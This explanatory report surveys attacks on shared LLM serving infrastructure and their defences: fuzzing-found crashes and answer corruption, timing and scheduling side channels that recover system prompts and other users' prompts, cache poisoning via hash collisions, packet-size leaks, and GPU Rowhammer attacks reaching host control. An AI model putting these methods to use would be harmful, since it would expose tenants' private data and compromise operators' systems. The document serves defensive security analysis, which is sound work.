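Many of these failures appear only when several requests overlap, so a test that sends one request at a time will miss them. In May 2026, *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* presented GRIEF, a fuzzer, which looks for such failures by automatically running the engine on many varied inputs. Each input is a timed trace, which lists when to send requests, cancel them, or disconnect. GRIEF shifts the times, adds and removes events, and joins pieces of different traces. It keeps the traces that cause anomalies or put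 the engine under high pressure and varies them further.

After each trace, GRIEF checks for crashes, hangs, severe slowdowns, memory that the engine has failed to free, and altered answers. Altered answers are the hardest to judge, because rounding can change a token on a healthy server. GRIEF therefore replays the trace under controlled conditions, with random sampling turned off, and finds the first position where the two answers differ. If y is the original token there and y′ is the replayed one, it computes

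Δ = log P(y′) − log P(y)

using the probabilities from the replay. If the original token is among the likeliest candidates and Δ is small, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near tie. For example, probabilities of 50 and 49 percent give a Δ of 0.02. Probabilities of 98 and 0.1 percent give about 6.9, which rounding can hardly explain. For some features GRIEF also follows the engine's record of cache blocks. It reports an anomaly there only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

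The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model. They report 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of which developers confirmed. Their breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven corrupted state that requests share, four caused slowdowns, and two caused crashes or hangs. Developers confirmed all seven corruption bugs but only two of the slowdowns, perhaps because it is harder to agree on when slowness is a bug.

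One crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model. A particular mix of valid requests made SGLang's scheduler track the loaded adapters incorrectly, which crashed the server. GRIEF found this crash within about two minutes. The server kept answering normally for a while after receiving the requests that caused the crash, so its logs did little to identify who had sent them.

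The worst slowdown came from a single attacking client that never had more than one request running. Before the attack, the eight other clients sharing the vLLM server completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and delays returned to normal once the attack stopped.

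The attacker's requests made the engine's main loop do more CPU work for every token. The operating system repeatedly paused that loop, leaving the GPU idle in between. These delays caused the slowdown, rather than a queue behind one long-running request. The researchers argue that their test of a small model on a fast GPU shows the engine is fragile even when it isn't overloaded. That seems right, but a larger model needs more GPU time per token, so the same CPU delay might slow it less.

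GRIEF found CVE-2026-7141, a cache bug that lets one request silently change the answer to another. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, running each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug. One problem required adding 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model correctly answered 87 when it ran alone, but alongside the triggering request it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The wrong answer was fluent and correctly formatted. A normal request had no such effect.

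The attacker apparently can't choose which wrong answer a user receives. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with unrelated text, the corrupted answers were bit-for-bit identical. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-7141 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* rates the effect on integrity as low, which may reflect this lack of control, but users still receive wrong answers.

### What the defences cost other users

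The simplest defence is a cap on the length of answers. It limits what any single request can consume, but it also truncates honest users' answers. *BenchOverflow* (2026) found that ordinary prompts with no adversarial wording can also produce excessively long output. A cap low enough to stop an 18,759-token chain of reasoning would also stop a model partway through a hard proof. A limit on image size is less of a burden on honest users, since most people can shrink a picture before sending it. Neither kind of cap prevents a crash like CVE-2026-54234. A generous cap on each answer also would not stop Fill and Squeeze, which can fill the cache with many requests.

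Admission control decides which requests may start. An engine could admit a request only after reserving memory for its longest possible answer, and then it would never have to evict a running request. Earlier engines did this and left much of their cache memory unused. Honest users would wait longer or pay higher prices. The engine could instead let small requests overtake a large one that doesn't fit. The large request would then no longer block the others, but someone with a long document might wait indefinitely unless the engine also sets a maximum wait.

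Under fair scheduling, tenants take turns based on how much service they have already received. One such scheduler, VTC, counts the tokens it has processed for each tenant and next serves the waiting tenant with the lowest count. A heavy but honest tenant waits longer at busy times but loses little when the server is quiet. VTC would probably weaken Fill and Squeeze from a single account, because the attacker's count would rise quickly. However, requests that are already running would keep their memory, and an attacker with ten accounts would get ten tenants' share of turns. Fair scheduling also fails against GRIEF's worst slowdown, because the scheduler can't make decisions while the operating system has paused the engine's loop.

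Per-tenant limits work best when they count the scarce resource, such as tokens, cache blocks or processor time. Limits on the number of requests are easier to explain to customers but easier to evade. GRIEF's attacker would have stayed within even a limit of one running request per customer. Strict limits also hurt customers whose honest use comes in bursts, such as a company that processes all its invoices on the last day of the month. Measurements of how much fair scheduling and per-tenant limits hurt such customers are hard to find, so operators have to set the limits largely by trial and error.

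Fuzzing before release doesn't slow or restrict requests. It uses GPU time and may delay new features, but that seems a small burden when two minutes on one GPU can reveal a crash. However, a fuzzer finds only some bugs, and each engine feature may need its own fuzzer extension. The GRIEF paper lists speculative decoding, the source of CVE-2026-54234, among the features that future extensions could cover. New flaws also keep appearing. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) reported another denial of service in SGLang's scheduler, in versions up to 0.5.19. Developers would therefore have to repeat the fuzzing for every release, and operators still need a way to restart a worker quickly when a bug gets through.

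## Leaks and poisoning through shared caches and response timing

A serving engine can reveal one tenant's prompt to another without a crash or a bug, because a reply starts sooner when prefix caching lets the engine skip part of the prefill. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the time saved on an NVIDIA A100 GPU running vLLM and a 7-billion-parameter model. With 2,119 shared tokens, the first output token took 149.6 milliseconds when the shared tokens were uncached and 32.8 milliseconds when they were cached. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. Addagada found an even larger gap with llama.cpp on an Apple M4 chip, so the effect comes from prefix caching itself, not vLLM's code.

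### Guessing another user's prompt

Suppose a doctor has just sent a chatbot the words "My patient Anna Keller has asthma". An attacker who knows how the message begins can send "My patient Anna Keller has diabetes", then the same sentence ending in "asthma", and time each reply. The correct guess matches more of the cached text, so its reply starts slightly sooner. The attacker adds that word to the known text and guesses the next one. The attack requires only an ordinary account and a cache that still holds the doctor's message.

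Testing a guess also stores it in the cache, so a second test of the same guess is fast whether or not the victim ever wrote it. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that this effect alone made one attack based on repeated guesses no better than chance. The attacker can clear the cache by flooding the engine with unrelated requests, but this also removes the victim's text, so someone has to send that text again before the next test.

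How hard it is to guess a cached prompt depends heavily on the engine's unit of reuse. SGLang can match prompts token by token, which lets an attacker test one token at a time. vLLM reuses only full blocks, normally of 16 tokens, so the attacker must guess all the unknown tokens in a block correctly at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a completely unknown block has about 10^83 possible contents.

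Addagada points out that this protection largely disappears when prompts follow a template. If a bank's software always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number, there are only 10^8 possible prompts. An attacker can check whether a particular account number is in the cache with a single request, and could use a customer list to find out whom the bank had recently served. Templated prompts are much more exposed than free conversation, where two users rarely begin with the same words.

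### Early Bird and PromptPeek

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes an attack on a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before each user's message. The target was a chatbot built with the FastChat framework on an SGLang server, which the attacker reached over a local network. The attacker loaded the system prompt into the cache by sending requests through the chatbot's template, which added the prompt automatically. The attacker then tested guesses about the prompt with direct requests, which contained only the attacker's own text. No other user had to be active, and the attacker could reload the prompt whenever it disappeared from the cache.

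In a comparison reported in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the attack succeeded 89 percent of the time on average and needed about 113 requests per token. The attack's classifier recognised 99 percent of cache hits and mistook 0.3 percent of misses for hits. At that rate, an attacker who tests a hundred wrong guesses would see at least one false hit about a quarter of the time, and so has to recheck apparent successes.

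Yan and Zhang repeated the attack on three models, using an engine that handled one request at a time, which makes timing easier to measure. The attack recovered the target in 6.2 percent of cases on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, 33.4 percent on one with 8 billion and 92.4 percent on one with 14 billion. Larger models take longer to process each token, so each cached token saves more time and the difference is easier to detect.

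*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptPeek, an attack that relies on the order of replies rather than on small differences in latency. SGLang can order its waiting requests by longest prefix match, so that the request with the longest cached prefix goes first. The attacker sends a batch of guesses together. If one of them matches the victim's prompt, it moves ahead of the others and its reply comes back first. A delay that affects all the replies equally doesn't disrupt the attack, because it doesn't change their order.

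Chu and colleagues list PromptPeek's success rates as 99 percent for a user's input, 98 percent for the template around it and 95 percent for whole prompts, using 148 to 306 requests per token. The number of requests needed may fall. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier papers understated the risk because they did little to make their attacks efficient. They use reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes better guesses, focusing especially on specialised terms that are hard to predict.

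OptiLeak also uses the order of replies. In Yan and Zhang's tests, it recovered between 67.6 and 81.8 percent of sensitive tokens, with similar results on the smallest and largest models. This fits the explanation above, since the scheduler moves a matching request forward even when the match saves very little time.

### How other traffic affects the attack

Most of these figures come from servers with little or no other traffic. In September 2026, Abu Bakar measured the timing signal on a vLLM server that real people were using (*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*). The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA GB10. The experiment timed each prompt twice, before and after it was cached, while other programs added a controlled amount of traffic.

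Abu Bakar measured the signal using Cohen's d, the difference between the average slow and fast times divided by their typical variation. With no added traffic, d was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 with two programs sending requests, and using four or eight made no further difference that the test could detect. Caching still saved time, but delays from waiting and batching varied so much that the saving was hard to see. Traffic had a similar effect when two GPUs shared the work of running the model, reducing d from 3.42 to 0.51.

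An attacker can respond by repeating the test and taking a majority vote. If one pair gives the right answer with probability p, an odd number k of independent pairs gives the right majority with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of k. The table gives Abu Bakar's results for three loads. "Overlap" is the share of a test's duration during which at least one added request was running. The last column applies the same formula to a target of 95 percent.

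| Added traffic | One pair correct | Majority of nine correct | Pairs needed for 95 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% | 89.5% | about 15 |
| 61% overlap | 52.5% | 56.2% | about 1,100 |
| Almost constant | 58.4% | 69.9% | about 90 |

No load removed the signal entirely. The signal was weakest at about 61 percent overlap and partly recovered when the server was constantly busy. Abu Bakar suggests that bursts of traffic disrupt the signal more than a steady load does, because they expose the two halves of a pair to different conditions.

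At 61 percent overlap, rebuilding a prompt becomes impractical. If each token takes a hundred guesses and each guess takes 1,100 pairs of requests, recovering one token takes more than 200,000 requests. Checking a single account number might still be possible. These estimates assume that the pairs are independent and that the attacker can keep restoring the cache to its earlier state, which is difficult when the secret belongs to another user. But a majority vote ignores the size of each time difference, so a better statistical method would need fewer pairs. An attacker can also wait until traffic is low, when response times are less noisy.

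According to Abu Bakar's account of PromptPeek, the amount of text it recovered stayed roughly stable up to about 200 concurrent users, then fell because memory pressure made the engine evict cached text sooner. An attacker can't overcome this by repeating measurements, as they can with noise, because the evicted text is no longer in the cache.

The contention study measured latency rather than the order of replies, so it is weak evidence of how well PromptPeek would work with fewer than 200 users. Its two small trials on SGLang were also inconclusive, partly because SGLang shared the GPU with the busy vLLM server even before the extra traffic began. Abu Bakar warns operators not to rely on heavy traffic as a defence.

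### Separate caches and salts

The simplest defence is to give every user a separate cache. A user's next message can still reuse the earlier part of their own conversation, but nobody can get a cache hit on text that someone else sent. Yan and Zhang found that, with this defence, the attacks did roughly no better than guessing.

How much separate caches slow responses depends on the model and on how often different users send the same text. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches delayed the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent with the 70-billion-parameter version. In a test built from longer conversations, the delay was 50 percent for Qwen3-235B and 118 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Across three datasets, reuse between users ranged from 9 percent for multi-turn chats to 63 percent for task prompts. Separate caches would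 therefore slow responses far more for a provider whose customers all use the same long instructions than for one whose customers write freely.

vLLM's optional cache salt achieves the same separation without physically dividing the cache, because requests with different salts never match. Operators can give one salt to each user, or one to each company if its employees trust one another. The value must be hard to guess, since an attacker who can send the victim's salt also shares the victim's cache.

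KVGov, Addagada's proposal, computes the salt from the user's identity and a server secret using HMAC, the same kind of keyed code that NVIDIA used to protect its messages. This adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. In simulation, KVGov reduced the success rate of three published attacks from 100 percent to zero, but Addagada acknowledges that both rates follow from how the simulation was set up. The simulated version of PromptPeek also compared latencies across a list of known prompts instead of reading the order of replies. The hash design is a better argument for KVGov, because if two users' requests cannot match, neither their timing nor their place in the queue can reveal a match.

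Addagada also proposes a way to recover most of the lost speed. The engine could leave the instructions that all users share unsalted and add the salt where their prompts begin to differ, instead of at the first block. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the engine would have to process 8 blocks instead of 133. Extrapolating from the A100 measurements, Addagada estimates that the first token would then take 41.2 milliseconds, which would keep about 93 percent of the benefit of full sharing. vLLM has no setting for where the salt should begin.

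Moving the salt also leaves the shared instructions in the shared part of the cache, where the Early Bird attack could still recover them. Addagada correctly argues that these instructions reveal nothing about individual users, but also notes that they often contain a company's confidential policies and tool definitions.

### Sharing only what seems safe

SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, tries to separate private text from harmless text. Each new cache block starts as private, so only its creator can reuse it. Checks then run in the background, without making the user wait, to determine whether everyone can reuse the block. Simple rules look for items such as phone numbers and email addresses. A 1-billion-parameter model checks text the rules don't flag, and the main model examines cases where the smaller model's confidence is low.

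In the conversation test, SafeKV reduced the delay from 50 to 12 percent for Qwen3-235B and from 118 to 34 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches. Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV prevented attackers from reliably telling cache hits from misses in more than 94 percent of test periods on average.

The remaining failures matter because a wrongly released block is exposed to every tenant. The small model's accuracy was about 97 percent on ordinary examples but fell to roughly 50 percent when a passage was private only given the earlier conversation. The main model did much better on such passages, at over 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but it checks only the cases that the small model flags as uncertain, so it can't correct mistakes that the small model makes with confidence.

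SafeKV also monitors released blocks for suspicious use and can make them private again. For each block, it divides the number of different users who hit it by the total number of hits. The paper gives two opposite descriptions of what triggers the safeguard. The design section describes a sudden rise in this ratio for a block that previously had about one user, while the security analysis describes a ratio that stays low because one attacker sends many requests. An attacker who spreads the guesses over many accounts would keep the ratio high and avoid the second trigger. In Chu and colleagues' test, the attacker did no better than chance after the safeguard was triggered.

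*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) also isolates prefixes selectively, and is due to be presented at the Middleware conference in December 2026. Promptfoo's *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction* lists the same preprint as PrefixWall, which was probably an interim title, since the conference version uses CacheSolidarity. Yan and Zhang did not include the system in their comparison of defences.

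### Mirage and its proof

Yan and Zhang's Mirage leaves the whole cache shared and uses a delay to hide cache hits. It relies on their observation that an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same text, which ordinary users seldom do. Mirage counts these continuations for each sensitive prefix. By default, the first one passes normally, and a second one soon afterwards puts the prefix into lockdown. If no more arrive, the lockdown lasts about 138 seconds.

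During lockdown, the engine still uses the cache, but Mirage holds back the reply until a cache miss would almost certainly have produced its first token. It sets this time at the 97th percentile of first-token times for recent misses, plus a safety margin. Mirage then delays every later token by the same amount, because otherwise the tokens that had built up behind the first would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. When several guesses arrive together, Mirage also releases their replies in random order, which defeats attacks like PromptPeek.

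The proof gives a minimum number of guesses for any attacker. Suppose the secret contains H bits of uncertainty, the attacker gets N free guesses before lockdown, and each later guess reveals at most δ bits. If the attacker must recover the secret with almost no chance of error, the number of guesses k satisfies

k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

when each free guess reveals at most one bit. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06. For a 17-bit secret, roughly one token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 131,000, and one free guess, the minimum is 1 + 16/0.06, or about 268 guesses.

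This result depends on three assumptions. First, all the guesses must count against the same prefix, which must already be in lockdown. Second, once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens must reveal nothing more about the cache. Third, no test can separate the first-token times of hits and misses by more than δ.

The third assumption is the weakest, because Yan and Zhang estimated δ by training a classifier to tell hits from misses, and a better classifier could find a larger difference. Their estimate of 0.06 came from a classifier that scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another of their classifiers, given all the timings of a single reply, scored 0.58 on Llama-3-8B. The same conversion turns that score into a δ of 0.16, which lowers the minimum for the 17-bit secret from 268 guesses to about 101. Operators can still use the proof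 to decide what to measure, but its guarantee is only as reliable as that measurement.

The first assumption raises a practical problem with accounts. If all users share one allowance, many harmless requests look like an attack. In Yan and Zhang's worst case, Mirage delayed 93 percent of them, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each logged-in user a separate allowance reduced that share to zero in simulation, but it also lets an attacker who can register a hundred accounts make a hundred guesses without delay. Mirage groups anonymous visitors together to prevent this, but that doesn't help against accounts that look legitimate.

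A patient attacker could also wait for each lockdown to end. In an artificial test where the secret always stayed in the cache, this attack recovered the secret 76.5 percent of the time. Yan and Zhang argue that a real engine would evict the secret during the wait. That seems right for a doctor's message but not for the system prompt of a popular chatbot, which every new visitor loads again. At 138 seconds per guess and Early Bird's average of 113 requests per token, the attacker would need more than four hours for each token. Operators can block this attack by also delaying the first guess, but this slows every user's first request to a sensitive prefix from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

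Yan and Zhang compared several defences on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with 64 tenants sharing one sensitive prefix and the server near capacity.

| Defence | Early Bird success | OptiLeak success | Time to first token near capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.4% | 81.8% | 542 ms |
| Separate caches | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1,858 ms |
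| Cache salt | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0.0% | 0.0% | 611 ms |

Mirage performs better near capacity because it reuses cached text, which the isolating defences make the GPU recompute for every tenant. In another test, the server with separate caches peaked at about 14 requests per second, and Mirage sustained about 1.6 times as many. At lower loads, the differences in the shared-prefix test were only a few milliseconds. Mirage's developers ran these tests themselves. A salt is much simpler to deploy correctly than Mirage, and a provider with spare capacity has little reason to accept Mirage's additional assumptions.

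### Packet sizes under speculative decoding

Cache isolation does not stop an eavesdropper on the network. Many services send each part of an answer as soon as it is ready, and under speculative decoding a part contains more tokens when more of the draft's guesses were correct. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet, so an internet provider or someone who controls a router can infer the pattern of correct and incorrect guesses.

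Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to identify medical questions. They recorded the packet sizes of up to 30 answers to each of 50 questions about diseases, then trained a classifier to identify the question from the packet sizes. Its accuracy was about 100 percent with REST, which drafts tokens by looking up similar text in a datastore, and 95 and 92 percent with two other methods. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

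Wei and colleagues also attacked a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away that used EAGLE to draft tokens. Their classifier identified 77.6 percent of the questions when the model's answers varied little between runs. Accuracy fell to 24 percent at the most random setting they tried. An earlier attack based on the time between packets reached at most 14.4 percent on the same server. They report that heavy load does not reduce the accuracy of their attack, but they simulated that load with a statistical model of delays instead of adding real traffic.

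The attack works much better when the attacker knows the exact questions in advance. When trained instead on a general list of common diseases, the classifier named a disease with similar symptoms in 23 to 36 percent of cases. That is too unreliable to diagnose one person, but it could be useful to someone monitoring many people.

A malicious customer can use the same pattern to extract the datastore behind REST. If several tokens arrive in one step, that sequence must be in the datastore, because REST copies its guesses from there. Wei and colleagues asked the model to continue phrases they had already extracted, and collected about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. They recommend filling such datastores only with public text.

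Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes hid the packet sizes and lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance, but it made packets about 230 times larger. Adding up to 48 random bytes made them five to nine times larger and brought accuracy close to chance for two of the methods, but accuracy for REST stayed between 27 and 34 percent for known questions. Providers can also combine the tokens from several steps before sending them. Combining 20 steps lowered accuracy for REST only to 52 percent, and it makes the answer appear in noticeable jumps. A service that handles medical questions could avoid the problem by turning off speculative decoding or by sending each answer all at once.

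### Cache-key collisions

The attacks described so far read from the cache. An attacker may also be able to insert data that another user's request will use. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this danger in popular serving frameworks and identified six ways to attack their caches.

An attacker can poison a shared cache through a hash collision. Two different texts can have the same hash, and an engine that compares only the hashes of blocks will treat them as identical. Suppose an attacker finds a text with the same hash as the first block of a company's standard instructions. The attacker sends this text first, and the engine stores its keys and values. When a customer of the company sends the real instructions, the engine finds a matching hash and loads the attacker's block. The model then answers as if the prompt had begun with the attacker's words.

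The engine uses the false block to compute the customer's later blocks and stores those under the hashes of the genuine instructions, so the next customer may reuse them too. A collision lets the attacker choose the text that replaces the victim's, whereas the cache bug that GRIEF found could change another user's answer but gave the attacker no control over the result.

How hard it is to construct a collision depends on the hash function. Functions made for lookup tables, such as the one built into Python, are fast but do not make collisions hard to construct. Even with an ideal 64-bit hash, an attacker could find two texts that collide after roughly 2^32 (four billion) attempts. Such a pair is enough if the attacker can persuade others to use one of the texts, for example by publishing it as a useful prompt template. Matching a text someone else has already chosen would take about 2^64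 attempts.

The fix is to use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find collisions. Finding any colliding pair by trial would take about 2^128 attempts. Hashing is a small part of the work of serving a request, so the stronger function should slow requests very little. The engine also has to hash everything that affects the stored values. If it hashes an image's pixels but not its width and height, two different images can receive the same hash however strong the function is. A secret salt for each tenant gives further protection, because the attacker can't calculate which hash to match.

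None of this protects a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns one whenever a new question is similar enough to an old one. An attacker can plant an answer with a question that resembles the victim's, without needing a collision. Semantic caches also leak more clearly than prefix caches because a hit skips the model entirely. In Yan and Zhang's tests, with 40 medical topics and no defence, an attacker could tell whether someone had asked about a given topic in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Salting the stored text doesn't make similar questions less similar, so Addagada concludes that the operator has to give each tenant a separate search index.

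## Rowhammer on GPU memory and the limits of error correction

Rowhammer flips bits in memory chips, whereas the attacks described so far work through software and timing. To use it on a GPU, the attacker has to run their own program on the card, either as a tenant who shares it or after breaking into a GPU worker.

### Rows, charge and refresh

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read from a row, the memory controller must first activate it, which copies the whole row into the bank's single buffer. A program that alternates between two rows of the same bank therefore forces a new activation each time.

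The charge in a memory cell leaks away, so the memory controller keeps refreshing it. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation cards, the controller sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds. Each command refreshes some of the rows, and together the commands refresh every row within 32 milliseconds. But each activation of a row disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes them leak a little faster. If a program activates a row often enough before its neighbours' next refresh, a weak cell in one of them flips.

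The number of activations this takes has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more closely. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite about 139,000 for DDR3, an older memory for ordinary computers, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. On GDDR6, they measured about 13,000 when hammering the row on one side of the target and 8,500 when hammering the rows on both sides.

### Decoy rows

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the memory chip looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows at a time, apparently about 16 on the GPUs in these studies.

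Attackers can exploit that limit with decoy rows. Suppose a program activates 24 rows in turn, and only one of them lies next to the target. The tracker fills up with the other 23, the chip uses its extra refreshes on their neighbours, and the target keeps losing charge. Timing also matters, because the chip doesn't sample every activation. Hu and colleagues found that their decoys worked best when the real hammering came in the last fifth of each refresh interval.

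Decoys use up activations, which are scarce on a GPU because each memory read takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly five times as long as on a CPU. A single thread can make about 100,000 activations before the refresh cycle ends. Spread over 24 rows, that is about 4,200 each, too few to flip any bits. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) solved this by running many threads in parallel and synchronizing them with the refresh commands. This raised the total to nearly 500,000 activations, or about 21,000 per row.

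GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, it produced eight bit flips in the four banks tested. One well-placed flip in an image-recognition model's weights lowered its accuracy by 56 to 80 percent. In response, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

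### Corrupting the GPU's page tables

A GPU's page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, roughly as an engine's block table does for the KV cache, but they cover all of the GPU's memory. They also isolate programs from each other, because a program can't reach memory that its page tables don't point to.

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, targeted GPU page tables. The Hacker News (2026) describes them as concurrent work. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic idea. The attacker flips one bit in an entry of their own page table so that the entry points to a page that holds another of their page tables. The attacker can then edit that second table as if it were ordinary data and make it point anywhere in GPU memory.

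Few flips are usable, because a flip in a low bit of the address changes it too little and a flip outside the address field doesn't change it at all. GPUBreach hammered six banks of an A6000 and found 34 flips, of which nine were usable. Those nine would move an address by 16 megabytes to 32 gigabytes.

The attacker also has to get a page table next to rows that they control. NVIDIA's driver normally stores page tables in an area well away from programs' data, but when that area is full, it takes more space from the general pool. GPUBreach deliberately fills the area and uses a side channel to detect when the driver has started a new one. If GPU memory is almost full, the new area pushes some data out to the host computer's memory, and the next access takes noticeably longer.

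Finding a usable bit flip took about three hours, and the attack itself then took 17 seconds on average. The researchers used it to read another program's memory and recovered the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges run with cuPQC, NVIDIA's encryption library. That 4.4 percent rate is high given that each key was in memory for less than a millisecond. Data that stays in memory for hours should be much easier to steal. The researchers also copied weights from an LLM inference server.

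GPUBreach used a single A6000, which may have been unusually vulnerable. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found bit flips on 16. The number ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, so an attacker can't assume that a flip found on one card will exist on another.

### What the IOMMU prevents

A GPU can read and write the host computer's memory directly, which speeds up transfers. Each entry in the GPU's page tables has a field that says whether the address is in GPU memory or host memory. An attacker who can edit the page tables can change this field. GDDRHammer changed it to read and write all of the host's memory, which took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials.

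The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a part of the host, is meant to stop this by checking every address a device asks for and allowing access only to regions that the operating system has opened to that device. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host only with the IOMMU switched off, and that this setting is a common default on Ubuntu Linux.

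GPUBreach gained root access to the host with the IOMMU switched on. The GPU still has to exchange messages with its driver, so the IOMMU must let it write to the driver's message buffers. The driver, which runs with the highest privileges on the host, didn't check that a message's stated length would fit into the space it had reserved. The attacker set this length too high, so the driver copied the message past the end of that space and overwrote its own pointers. This let the attacker change a few bytes anywhere in the operating system's memory, which they used to change the record of which user their program belonged to.

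The IOMMU worked as designed, but Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. They assumed the attacker had already learned certain addresses in the operating system through another side channel. They also confirmed the host part of the attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a newer server card, but only with simulated bit flips, because they couldn't produce real ones on either.

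All three page-table attacks ran with ECC off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers offered such cards with ECC disabled by default, which avoids losing about 6 percent of memory and up to 10 percent of speed.

### How ECC can make an error worse

ECC stores check bits along with the data. The (8,4) extended Hamming code, which stores four data bits in an eight-bit word, is small enough to work through by hand. Number the positions from 1 to 8. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and the other four hold check bits. A word is valid if the number of ones is even in the whole word and in each of these groups:

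- group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If one bit flips, the total number of ones becomes odd. The flipped bit's position is the sum of the values of the groups that fail, where A counts as 1, B as 2 and C as 4. If one bit flips but no group fails, the flipped bit is in position 8. The table shows what happens when one, two or three bits flip in the all-zero word, which is valid.

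| Flipped positions | Word in memory | Groups that fail | Total ones | What the decoder does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 00100000 | A, B (sum 3) | odd | flips position 3 back: correct |
| 3, 5 | 00101000 | B, C (sum 6) | even | reports an error it can't repair |
| 3, 5, 7 | 00101010 | A (sum 1) | odd | flips position 1: wrong |

In the second row, the total is even but some groups fail. A single flip can't cause this, so the decoder detects an error that it can't repair, called a detected uncorrectable error. In the third row, the word looks exactly like a different valid word, 10101010, with position 1 flipped. The decoder changes it to that word, and the four data bits now read 1101 instead of 0000. The word now has four wrong bits instead of three, but the decoder reports that it has corrected an error.

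Any two valid words differ in at least four bits, so a word with three flips can be one flip away from the wrong valid word. Random faults rarely flip three bits in the same word, but an attacker can keep hammering until that happens.

### GPUThor

ECC was effective against the earlier attacks because they produced so few bit flips. GPUThor, which became public in August 2026, produced far more. It comes from the same University of Toronto group as GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

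Earlier attacks mostly activated the real row and the decoys equally often, so the real row received only a small share of the activations. Repeating the reads of the real row didn't help, because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues prevented this by spreading the requests over the GPU's threads. They also inferred that the memory chip applies its countermeasures only about once every 72 refresh intervals, where earlier work had assumed every interval. An attacker can therefore activate the real row about eight times in each of five intervals, mixed in with decoys, and then spend a sixth interval entirely on decoys. The real row received up to 110,000 activations per refresh cycle, while the minimum for a flip on these cards was between 12,300 and 15,800.

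With ECC off, the researchers hammered four banks on each of four card models for a day per bank. They found the equivalent of about 72,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, 75,000 on the A4500, 114,000 on the A6000 and 377,000 on the A5000. A complete page-table attack on the A6000, including the search for a usable flip, took about one minute, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

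The table compares the five attacks. The flip rates are those that GPUThor's developers collected for the A6000.

| Attack | Flips per GB | Furthest result | ECC | IOMMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | inaccurate image models | off | not involved |
| GeForge | 18 | control of the host | off | off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | control of the host | off | on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | control of the host | off | off |
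| GPUThor | 114,000 | control of the host | on | on for triple flips, off for double flips |

At such rates, flips sometimes land close together. Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 cases of two flips within 16 bytes and two cases of three flips within 16 bytes. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

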